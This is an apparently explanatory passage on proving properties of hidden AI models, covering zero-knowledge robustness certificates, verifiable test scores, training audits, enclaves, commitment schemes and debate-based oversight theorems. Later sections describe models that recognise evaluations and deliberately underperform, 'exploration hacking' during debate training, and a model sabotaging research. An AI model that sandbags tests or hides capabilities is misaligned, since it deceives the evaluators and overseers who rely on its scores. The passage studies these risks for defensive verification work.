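| Digits | 3 of 1,024 | Sigmoid | 327 s | 14 s | 31 MB | 97 |
| Digits | 3 of 1,024 | Tanh | 334 s | 14 s | 32 MB | 99 |
| Medical queries | 1 of 128 | ReLU | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 54 |
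| Human or machine text | 1 of 128 | ReLU | 20 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 3 |
| Lunar robot | 2 of 64 | ReLU | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB | 18 |

The headline figures of about five minutes to prove and ten seconds to check are for the largest digit networks, which have 2.9 million parameters (the weights and similar numbers that a network learns). Without any secrecy, CROWN certifies the same networks in about half a second.

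The last column ranges from every digit image tried on one network to three texts in a hundred. These counts depend heavily on the radius, since any network is robust if the radius is small enough. Zhong and colleagues give the radii only in the settings of their public code, so readers can learn little from the counts alone about how much tampering a network could withstand. A low count may mean that the network is fragile or that CROWN's limits are too loose.

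The timed program also doesn't keep the weights secret. Zhong and colleagues simplified it by using versions of the cryptographic tools that lack the zero-knowledge property, and they warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would slow the prover by only a small constant factor.

Until PANDA and Azkaban, the main system of this kind was *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which addresses a fairness problem. A bank won't reveal its lending model, but a customer wants to know that race or gender didn't affect the decision. *FairProof* turns this into a question about robustness. For each combination of the sensitive features, the bank calculates how far the customer's other details could change before the decision changed. It puts the smallest of these distances on the customer's certificate. The bank also commits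 to its model beforehand, so that it can't use a different one for each customer.

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and within each region it computes a linear formula. FairProof starts in the region that contains the customer's details and works outwards until it reaches a border where the decision changes. This worked well for tiny networks. On a standard German credit dataset, a certificate took just over a minute and was 43.5 kilobytes. But each extra neuron can double the number of regions, and FairProof has to work through them in advance.

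Zhong and colleagues ran both systems on one of FairProof's own networks, with ten hidden neurons. PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof 66, though FairProof's proof was about 200 times smaller and quicker to check. The speed comparison slightly favours PANDA, because its timed version skips the zero-knowledge part and because Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite the unreleased half of FairProof. A fairer comparison could easily erase the twofold difference, but not the difference on larger networks. On the smallest digit network, with 20 hidden neurons, FairProof spent 32 minutes on preparation and then failed all five tests, four by running for over an hour and one by exceeding 512 GB of memory.

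Other researchers have made different trade-offs:

- Han (2025), in *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, avoids the exact calculation by running the secret network on randomly chosen inputs. Like Google's 9,024 tests, this can miss rare failures.
- Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, run CROWN as a joint computation between the customer and the developer, which takes up to 200 seconds. The customer's input stays private too, but Zhong and colleagues point out that the method assumes the developer follows the rules and gives outsiders nothing to check.
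- In *FairZK* (2025), the developer proves that a model is fair overall, using its weights and summary information about its inputs. This avoids issuing a certificate for each customer, but the guarantee is about groups of people and not about any one decision.

### The architecture stays public

A checker must know the network's architecture to verify PANDA's proof, so the public statement includes the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the activation functions. Only the learned weights and any details of the training method that the developer doesn't disclose stay hidden.

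Publishing the architecture but keeping the weights secret suits a hospital that has trained an ordinary network on confidential patient records, because the architecture is already well known and the weights could expose the patients. It doesn't suit a developer who has found a better architecture and fears that others will build on it, because proving that even one model is robust would require publishing the design.

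Zhong and colleagues suggest padding the network with dummy layers and weights to hide its exact dimensions. Like the extra states in a padded ranking function, the padding makes the proof take more computation. It hides only sizes, so if the secret is a new kind of layer, the checker still needs the rule for that layer to check it.

Cryptographers have begun to remove this limitation from a related kind of proof, which shows that a hidden network produced a given output. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* that earlier proofs about image-recognition networks revealed everything from the order of the layers to the shortcuts between them. In their scheme, the developer commits to the architecture as well as the weights, and proves that the committed architecture is valid. When they proved 64 outputs together for VGG16, a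 well-known image network, their scheme was only 30 per cent slower than the best one that reveals the architecture. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026) expect their scheme, described in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, to work for networks with up to a billion parameters.

So cryptography doesn't seem to require the disclosure that PANDA makes. Someone would still have to combine these schemes with CROWN, which may be feasible because CROWN is largely matrix arithmetic and the newer schemes handle that well. But the developer would have to hide which calculations CROWN makes as well as the numbers in them.

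### From three million parameters to a trillion

Mistral Large 4, a language model whose size is public, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly 360,000 times as many as PANDA's largest network.

Zhong and colleagues calculate that PANDA's running time grows at most with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. Reaching a trillion parameters by widening the layers alone would require making each about 600 times as wide, and the proof could take 600³, or roughly 200 million, times as long. A proof that took 226 seconds could then take around 1,500 years on one core. This estimate is crude and probably too pessimistic. In the tests, widening two hidden layers from 20 neurons to 1,024 only raised the time from 43 seconds to 102, and a large company could use thousands of cores.

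More computing power wouldn't solve every problem, though. PANDA's backward pass depends on only weights multiplying a neuron's output, but language models use attention, which multiplies computed values together. CROWN's lines also leave a little slack at each layer, and over dozens of layers that slack can grow until the final limits are too loose to be useful.

### What a promise about one input is worth

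A robustness certificate covers only a small neighbourhood around one input, so a developer who chooses the inputs can certify the easy cases and omit the rest, a risk that Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. FairProof avoids this by issuing a certificate for whatever input the customer submits. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, add that such certificates also avoid the tricks developers can use to inflate a model's test scores, but note that the customer gets no guarantee before the model is in use. If the certificates gave exact distances, a rival who collected enough of them could also trace where the model's answers change, so here too a precise specification can leak information about the model.

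Certifying every possible input is infeasible for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.1, each certificate covers a fifth of each pixel's range, so covering every possible image would take 5<sup>784</sup> certificates, a number with 548 digits.

The certificate shows only that the network gives x₀ and its neighbours the same label, which may be wrong. For example, a network that labels every picture as a seven is perfectly robust.

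For a language model, even defining a small change is hard. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a typing error or a synonym that shouldn't alter a patient's predicted risk. The network represents words as lists of numbers, but a synonym may be numerically far from the original word and an antonym may be close to it. Someone trying to get a dangerous request past a safety filter can also rewrite the whole request, and no small radius covers a change that large.

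The worries that lead people to want safety proofs for advanced AI are even further from what a robustness certificate covers. They concern what a system is trying to achieve and what it does over a long series of actions. A system could deceive its users and still have a valid certificate, because it could deceive them just as reliably after a small change to its input.

PANDA is best suited to a different kind of system, a small network with few inputs and a precisely defined task. In general, PANDA proves that certain combinations of a network's outputs stay below stated limits for every input in a box. The box can be large, and the outputs don't have to be scores for labels.

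Suppose the developer of the valve controller replaced the secret formula with a secret neural network whose inputs are the old opening and the pressure. The developer could rescale these inputs so that a single box covers every old opening from 0 to 80 per cent and every pressure from 0 to 10, and prove that the new opening is at most 80 per cent. Because the valve starts shut, this guarantee would have the same scope as the original two-line certificate, provided that the developer handled rounding as Azkaban does.

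If CROWN's limits are too loose over such a large box, the developer could divide each input's range into ten parts and prove the claim for each of the 100 smaller boxes. PANDA took 23 seconds for its smallest digit network, so 100 proofs at that speed would take less than 40 minutes. The method becomes impractical with more inputs, because ten inputs would need ten billion boxes.

Networks this small have serious uses. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* applies related methods, without hiding the weights, to networks that estimate the distance an aircraft needs to stop. A manufacturer could have commercial reasons to hide the weights of such a network from a regulator's other clients.

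PANDA's division of labour should also remain useful if a better method replaces CROWN, since a better search can produce tighter limits without a new kind of proof. PANDA can already accept lower lines with any slope between 0 and 1, so it can use those from α-CROWN, an improved version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes to tighten the limits. But few people would worry about someone copying the networks that PANDA can handle.

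## Proving test results for a model that outsiders cannot inspect

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is robust, let alone honest, but its developer can test it and publish the score. A zero-knowledge proof can support that score because it only has to cover the calculations the model made during the test. The developer can then claim that the model behind a particular cryptographic commitment got this score on this test, and that it is the same model users are using.

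*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove test results for a model that outsiders cannot inspect. The method uses zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without contacting the prover. It is meant to catch a developer that invents a score, or that tests a carefully trained model and then serves its customers a cheaper one.

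### From a hidden model to a public score

The method has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, and a program called ezkl converts the model's operations into equations.
2. The developer runs the model on each question in a public test and proves that weights with this hash lead to this answer.
3. The developer publishes the combined result.
4. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produce it.

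In step 3 the developer can publish all the answers with their proofs, or only the score. With all the answers, readers can calculate the score themselves and look for problems the developer didn't mention. They might find, for example, that a face-recognition system with a good average does badly on women or on people with darker skin. But a rival could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. To prevent this, the developer can make a further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score, but this also hides any differences in performance between groups.

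The challenges in step 4 save a lot of work because the developer can answer customers immediately and make a proof only when someone asks for one. Suppose the developer secretly uses a cheaper model for one answer in ten, and that model's answers always differ from the committed model's. A customer who challenges 50 answers at random has only about a 1 in 200 chance of missing every substitution. If the cheaper model gives the same answer, the developer passes the challenge, because the proof shows only that the committed weights can produce the answer, not that the developer used them.

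South and colleagues tested a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. Proving one token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step, took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, though checking the proof took under three seconds. Proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the zkLLM system takes about 15 minutes to prove an output from a model with up to 13 billion parameters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes such proofs as too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting by the organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for the largest models as increasingly plausible in the coming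 years.

As with PANDA, South and colleagues' proofs hide the weights but reveal the general architecture. Guo and colleagues' architecture-hiding proofs might remove this limitation.

### Proving how the developer trained the model

A customer can't learn from a test score what went into the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which also covers training. The developer commits to every training example and to the final weights, then proves that training on those examples, in a random order it didn't choose, produced those weights. Anyone can then propose a question about the data or the weights, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof. An author might ask whether the data include her book, and a social media user might ask whether a recommendation system is hiding certain posts. A customer could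 also ask whether the test questions were in the training data, although a simple search would miss reworded questions.

Proving training is harder than proving a single answer, partly because training changes each weight by tiny amounts. A change of 0.0004 disappears if the proof keeps only three decimal places. ZkAudit therefore rounds to the nearest value instead of always rounding down, which improved accuracy by up to 11 per cent. It also lets the developer choose the precision. Doubling the precision roughly doubles the work. For one image, proving a training step took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision reported and 328 seconds at eight times that precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a small recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier.

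ZkAudit hides a model's weights and data but makes its architecture public. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to hide the architecture too, for training runs thousands of times larger. The method is meant to let governments check, for example, that a company has kept to a limit on computing power. The European Union's AI Act already uses a computing-power threshold, but regulators have to rely on what companies report.

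Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a full specification of the training procedure, including the architecture.
2. During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes.
3. A device that the auditor trusts hashes the traffic on the cables between machines, so that the developer can't invent a training run that never happened.
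4. The auditor picks a training step and some random entries in its results. The developer reruns that step from saved weights and proves that the entries match the earlier hashes and follow from one another by the operations in the specification.

The developer makes the proof in step 4 with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, as Google did for its quantum circuit. The checking program is public and the same for every model, but it reads the specification as a secret input. An auditor sees only the specification's hash, but could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The specification also includes details such as the order of the data and the rule for updating the weights, so the developer can hide much of its training method.

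Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every entry in a result. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, 4,605 random checks will miss all the errors with a probability of about 10<sup>−20</sup>. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the probability rises to about 1 per cent. The auditor chooses the sample only after the developer has published the hashes, so the developer can't retry in private, as Google could have.

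Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add $2 million to $10 million to a $100 million training run. Most of the extra cost comes from making the run exactly repeatable. Chips round as they add, so the total depends slightly on the order in which they add the numbers, and forcing a fixed order slows the chips down. The auditor's challenges would cost about $326,000. Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips.

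Very little of this exists yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested communication between chips and measured the slowdown from making computation repeatable, which was between 1.6 and 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, but they only estimated the overhead of proving. When they wrote, nobody had proved in zero knowledge how a complete language model's weights change during training, in the arithmetic that the chips use. They call this the riskiest part of their plan, and their first target is a model with a million parameters. They list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years.

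The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token and include several of the largest current models. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (Manifund, 2026), a grant application by a member of the team, describes prototypes as future work. The applicant thinks that if the project fails, it will most likely be because every method it finds either costs too much or could be defeated by an attacker. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes that auditors rerun samples of the work in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B".

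### A processor that signs the result

A developer who needs a proof sooner can use special hardware. Many modern processors can set aside an enclave, a protected area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. Through a process called attestation, the processor can also sign a statement of which software the enclave is running, using a key that never leaves the chip.

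*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test a secret model with secret questions inside an enclave. The enclave starts up with public software, and the developer and the auditor each check the processor's signature. The developer then sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single score, with a signed statement that links the score to hashes of the model and the test. When customers use the model later, it runs in an enclave again, and each answer comes with a signature showing that the tested model produced it.

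Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. They report a figure of 21.7, but that compares two machines without enclaves. The prototype cost more mostly because its enclave couldn't use a graphics chip. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and they expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost as little as five times the normal amount. The prototype produced nearly two tokens a second, while South and colleagues needed 46 minutes per token for a model 32,000 times smaller.

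Companies have already tried enclaves on a leading model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including GPT-2, an old model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with a Gemini model in which the evaluator couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. An enclave can also hide the architecture by running the developer's private code in a sandbox that stops the code from interfering with the test.

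The drawback of attestation is that the person checking it has to trust the company that made the processor, the way it guards its signing keys, and the physical security of the machine. A cryptographic proof instead requires trust in the mathematics, the setup and the software that turned the model into equations. Researchers have found several ways to break into enclaves, and *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A government testing a rival country's model in that country's own data centre would have good reason to doubt the result.

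A developer who makes zero-knowledge proofs can keep the weights on its own computers, so a flaw like the one in Google's simulator lets it cheat but doesn't expose the model. If the developer instead sends its weights to an enclave on someone else's machine, whoever breaks the enclave may get them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' processors, so that people can choose which one to trust. A false result is then less likely to go unnoticed, but breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to leak the model or the test.

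### Checking one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues wanted a check fast enough for everyday use. The developer commits to the weights and to the value of every neuron during a calculation. The checker picks a random neuron in the last layer and confirms that its value follows from the weights and the neurons that feed into it. The checker then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. They first considered checking neurons scattered across the network, but when one model replaced another, the discrepancies usually appeared only in the later layers, which every path from output to input passes through.

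Making such a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments with an image classifier and a language model of 7 billion parameters, the path check detected every substitute that behaved very differently from the original. But the formal guarantee covers only such substitutes. The check might miss a model that the developer had altered slightly, for instance by training away a few safety refusals. There is also no proof that a determined cheat can't forge values that pass the check, though Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways to forge them and all failed.

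The check also reveals some of the values inside the model each time, so it isn't zero-knowledge. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add that property, which would make the proofs slower. For a developer worried about rivals, their current version is the least suitable of these methods:

| Method | What it hides | What a checker must trust | What its designers tried it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Weights | Cryptography and the conversion software | Models with up to about a million parameters |
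| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Weights and training data | Cryptography and the proving software | Small image and recommendation models |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Weights, data, architecture and much of the training method | Cryptography and the device on the cables | Not yet built |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Weights and test questions | The maker of the processor | A language model with 8 billion parameters |
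| Anchuri and colleagues | Only the values that nobody samples | Cryptography, and experiments suggesting that forgery is hard | A language model with 7 billion parameters |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where nobody will trust hardware, and sampling or enclaves for busier services. Developers may adopt proofs of which model is in use first, because these also help them detect tampering by their own staff. Anthropic reports that it has built a prototype that checks, on its live service, whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

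### When the developer has seen the questions

All these methods can work as designed and still produce a misleading certificate. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examines the unstated assumption in many certification schemes that a model will do as well on new data as it did on the audit data. A developer who knows the audit data in advance can deliberately make this false. In one demonstration, a model scored over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on fresh examples from the same source.

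Of the nine published schemes in the study, three were vulnerable as described, and three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, as their descriptions suggest. The cryptography was sound in every case. A commitment doesn't help if the developer makes it after seeing the test, because it then fixes a model that the developer has already prepared for the audit. A proof of training may not help either. ZkAudit lets a developer prove which training data it used, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't protect against manipulated data.

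The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor tests it on fresh data that are independent of the model and its training. The researchers prove that a model that passes this audit has the certified property on data from the same source, up to a small error. Google's program followed a similar rule by generating its test inputs from the circuit itself.

This is a serious restriction because most well-known AI tests are public. An auditor also can't safely reuse a test once the developer has learned much of it, and with an ordinary zero-knowledge proof the developer has to see every question to run the model on it. Enclaves have an advantage here because, if the developer sees only the final score, the auditor can keep the questions secret and may be able to reuse them.

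### When the model recognises the test

South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, a chemistry exam might be a poor measure of whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Outside reviewers have to judge how relevant the exam is, because a proof can only show that the model took it.

A model may also behave differently when it's being tested. South and colleagues compare a developer who swaps models after an audit to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in emissions tests. But Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in both settings, and it cut emissions only when it detected a test. If the company had published a commitment to that software before the test, the software in every car on the road would have matched it.

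The same thing could happen with the valve controller. Suppose the auditor tests it only with whole-number pressures, while the gauge on the real tank gives decimals. A controller that stays within the 80 per cent limit only for whole numbers would pass every test, though the original two-line certificate would have ruled it out. The developer could truthfully prove that it passed and that the same controller is on the tank.

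Schnabl and colleagues mention models that intentionally underperform during evaluations among the problems auditors face. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. A model that concealed its skill at hacking would get a valid certificate showing that it had none. New questions wouldn't prevent this if the model could still recognize them as test questions.

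One possible defence is to test the model on a random sample of its real work, so that the tests look no different from ordinary use. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers contain no failures, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails less than once in a thousand answers. If each answer takes 15 minutes to prove, one machine would need about a month to prove them all. But a single failure in a million answers might cause a disaster, and ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about three million answers.

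Auditors could also look inside the model. The enclave provider Tinfoil (2026) describes a proposal by the think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors record a model's internal activity inside an enclave without taking the weights away. An auditor might find signs in the recording that the model was treating a question as a test. The processor could attest that the recording was genuine, but customers would still have to trust the auditor's interpretation.

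## Safety theorems that hold for any system meeting stated assumptions

A developer that doesn't want to describe its system can try to prove a theorem about every system that meets certain assumptions, as cryptographers do with security reductions. Cryptographers rarely know how to prove that a scheme is unbreakable, so they prove that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

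### Breaking a commitment would solve a hard problem

Torben Pedersen's 1991 commitment scheme has a short reduction. The scheme uses two public numbers, g and h, and multiplication in which numbers wrap around at a large prime. Multiplying g by itself enough times gives h, but nobody knows how many times. Finding that number is the discrete logarithm problem. The circuits in Google's proof attack the elliptic-curve version of this problem.

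To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random number r and publishes

C = g<sup>m</sup>h<sup>r</sup>.

To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and r. Suppose a cheat finds a way to open the same C as a different number m′, using some r′. Then

g<sup>m</sup>h<sup>r</sup> = g<sup>m′</sup>h<sup>r′</sup>.

Collecting the powers of g on one side and the powers of h on the other gives g<sup>m−m′</sup> = h<sup>r′−r</sup>, and therefore

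h = g<sup>(m−m′)/(r′−r)</sup>.

The exponent is the discrete logarithm that nobody knew how to find. The division always works, because if r′ equalled r, m′ would have to equal m.

The same steps work with small numbers, such as g = 2 and h = 13 in arithmetic that wraps around at 23. The powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps, so exponents wrap around at 11. A commitment to 5 with r = 3 is 2<sup>5</sup> × 13<sup>3</sup>, which wraps around to 16. A cheat could also open it as 1 with r = 2, because 2 × 13<sup>2</sup> wraps around to 16. The exponent that turns 2 into 13 is then (5 − 1)/(2 − 3) = −4, which wraps around to 7, and 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 wraps around to 13. The cheat could also have found this exponent by trying all eleven powers, but nobody can try them all when the prime is hundreds of digits long.

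The reduction turns any method of cheating, including those nobody has thought of yet, into a method of finding discrete logarithms. It applies to every program that follows the formula for C, regardless of who wrote it or what secret it protects. Pedersen could therefore publish the whole proof, and a company that uses the scheme only needs to state that its software follows the formula.

The proof assumes that nobody knows which power of g equals h. Someone who made h by calculating g<sup>7</sup> knows the exponent and can open any commitment as any number. Careful users therefore derive h from a hash of a public phrase, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody chose h dishonestly. Here, outsiders can check the assumption without learning a secret.

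### Two models arguing before a weaker judge

The nearest counterpart in AI safety is a series of theorems about debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

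For example, suppose Alice, one of the models, states that there are 78,498 primes below a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test a million, so Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds a single number remains for the judge to test.

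Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to fast calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate, provided both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take impractically long. The theorem doesn't depend on how the debaters work internally, so publishing it gives rivals no architecture to copy.

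However, it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy for what real models might do. In their one small experiment, a judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debating programs chose them.

### When neither side can find the lie

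Real models have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Alice and Bob can both see from a quick test that she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which is impractical. The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

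Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob then has to find a faulty step, which he can do with about as much computing power as Alice used. The person may need to judge only one step, but the debaters have to produce all of them, so an AI that wrote a large program would have to explain how and why every piece works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also checked one of their theorems in Lean.

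*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets Alice split claims into subclaims, but no longer requires Bob to find the lie. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, and Alice has to pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If one lie is hidden among ten subclaims, Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the lie is either, so she can't find an estimate that is far off, and she earns almost no reward.

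They prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. The computing power he needs, relative to hers, includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into very few parts for Bob to need not much more computing power than she does.

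The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined an argument's sensitivity to small errors. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake. Any specialist could have done so because the proof was public, as was the simulator in which Trail of Bits found Google's mistakes.

### A guarantee for every question

Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a guarantee for each question.

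In the main example, Alice claims that most of the published papers on a subject support some statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and she lists 66 that support it. If her claim is false, at most 49 of the papers really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single mistake would have overturned the majority, and Bob would have had to check them all. The rules therefore let Bob reject an argument that depends too much on individual subclaims, and Alice then loses.

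Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this dependence. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ. With 66 papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50. If Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of finding an error is at least 1/ρ.

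The debate then repeats on the subclaim that Bob picked. Suppose this happens d times before a person judges the last one, and that Alice loses if her argument's sensitivity ever exceeds ρ. Li and colleagues prove that:

- If Alice's original claim is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, whatever she does.
- If it is true, she can always win by being honest, provided she can find an argument that stays within the limit and can answer every subclaim in it.

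With ρ = 4 and five rounds, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 4,700 debates would expose it with 99 per cent probability. If Alice split every claim into 99 parts, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about human judgement only by asking people questions can do fundamentally better. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in principle, the number of bits a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the judge may not have to read much of each debate.

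The theorem assumes that the human answers the last question correctly. It also excludes long mathematical proofs, because a thousand-step proof fails if any step is wrong, which gives it a sensitivity of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could settle mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for vaguer subclaims.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. They replace the debaters with a single model that a checker questions. Some of their protocols hold even against a dishonest model with unlimited computing power, while others, like Pedersen's scheme, hold only against one with limited computing power. The protocols, too, need either conclusions that still hold if a few answers are wrong or a source of answers with a special algebraic structure.

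The objection has less force against the October protocol, which came out three months later. Bob only has to calculate the weights and pick at random in that protocol. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so he can be much weaker than Alice, but somebody still has to make sure he follows the rules.

### From a theorem about a game to a claim about a system

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to add to such a theorem. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Theirs is hypothetical. An AI company uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research in an offline data centre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and worries that the model might sabotage the results.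 The company trains the model by debate and continues the training while the model is in use. It then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays that well nearly always gives correct answers.
3. The error rate stays low while the model is in use.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

A debate theorem mainly supports the second claim, for which the company also needs evidence that its judges are reliable. The fourth claim restricts the argument to settings where serious harm would require many bad actions.

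The first claim has a gap that Buhl and colleagues don't know how to close. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them. It could then look fully trained while keeping habits that better play would have removed. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that ruling it out will take new techniques for looking inside the model, and they conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

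Other researchers have found further gaps between the game and the system. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus on what models can learn, since training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater could establish the correct answer and still influence how the judge interprets the evidence or decides later questions. Practical experience is also limited, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

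### Proving something about the tank

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states what must or must not happen there. The verifier provides a proof, or some other measurable assurance, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

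The claim that the valve never opens beyond 80 per cent was about the controller's commands. The tank's owner cares more about the pressure, and a proof about pressure needs a world model. Suppose the pressure can rise by at most 2 units a second, and can't rise at all while the valve is at least 25 per cent open. The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 9 units.

If the pressure in the tank starts at 9 or below, any controller that opens the valve to at least 25 per cent whenever the gauge reads above 7 will meet this specification. When the pressure is at most 7, it can be at most 9 a second later. When it is above 7, the valve is open far enough to stop it from rising. The theorem is about the tank, so anyone can publish it without describing a controller.

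The secret controller adds a times the old opening to b times the pressure, where a is one half and b is 4. It meets the condition because a is not negative and 7b, which is 28, is at least 25. The developer can commit to a and b and prove both facts in zero knowledge, without revealing either number. The public theorem and this proof guarantee that the tank's pressure stays safe, provided the world model is right. The model is wrong if the real valve can stick.

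### Whether the world model is itself a secret

Reading this world model would teach a rival only about a tank. An AI system that writes software, gives business advice and talks to millions of people would need a far richer one. If a world model predicted the effects of such actions accurately enough to show that they were harmless, somebody could connect it to a search program and test millions of plans to find one that achieved their aims. That would make the model a planning tool at least as valuable as the system it was used to make safe.

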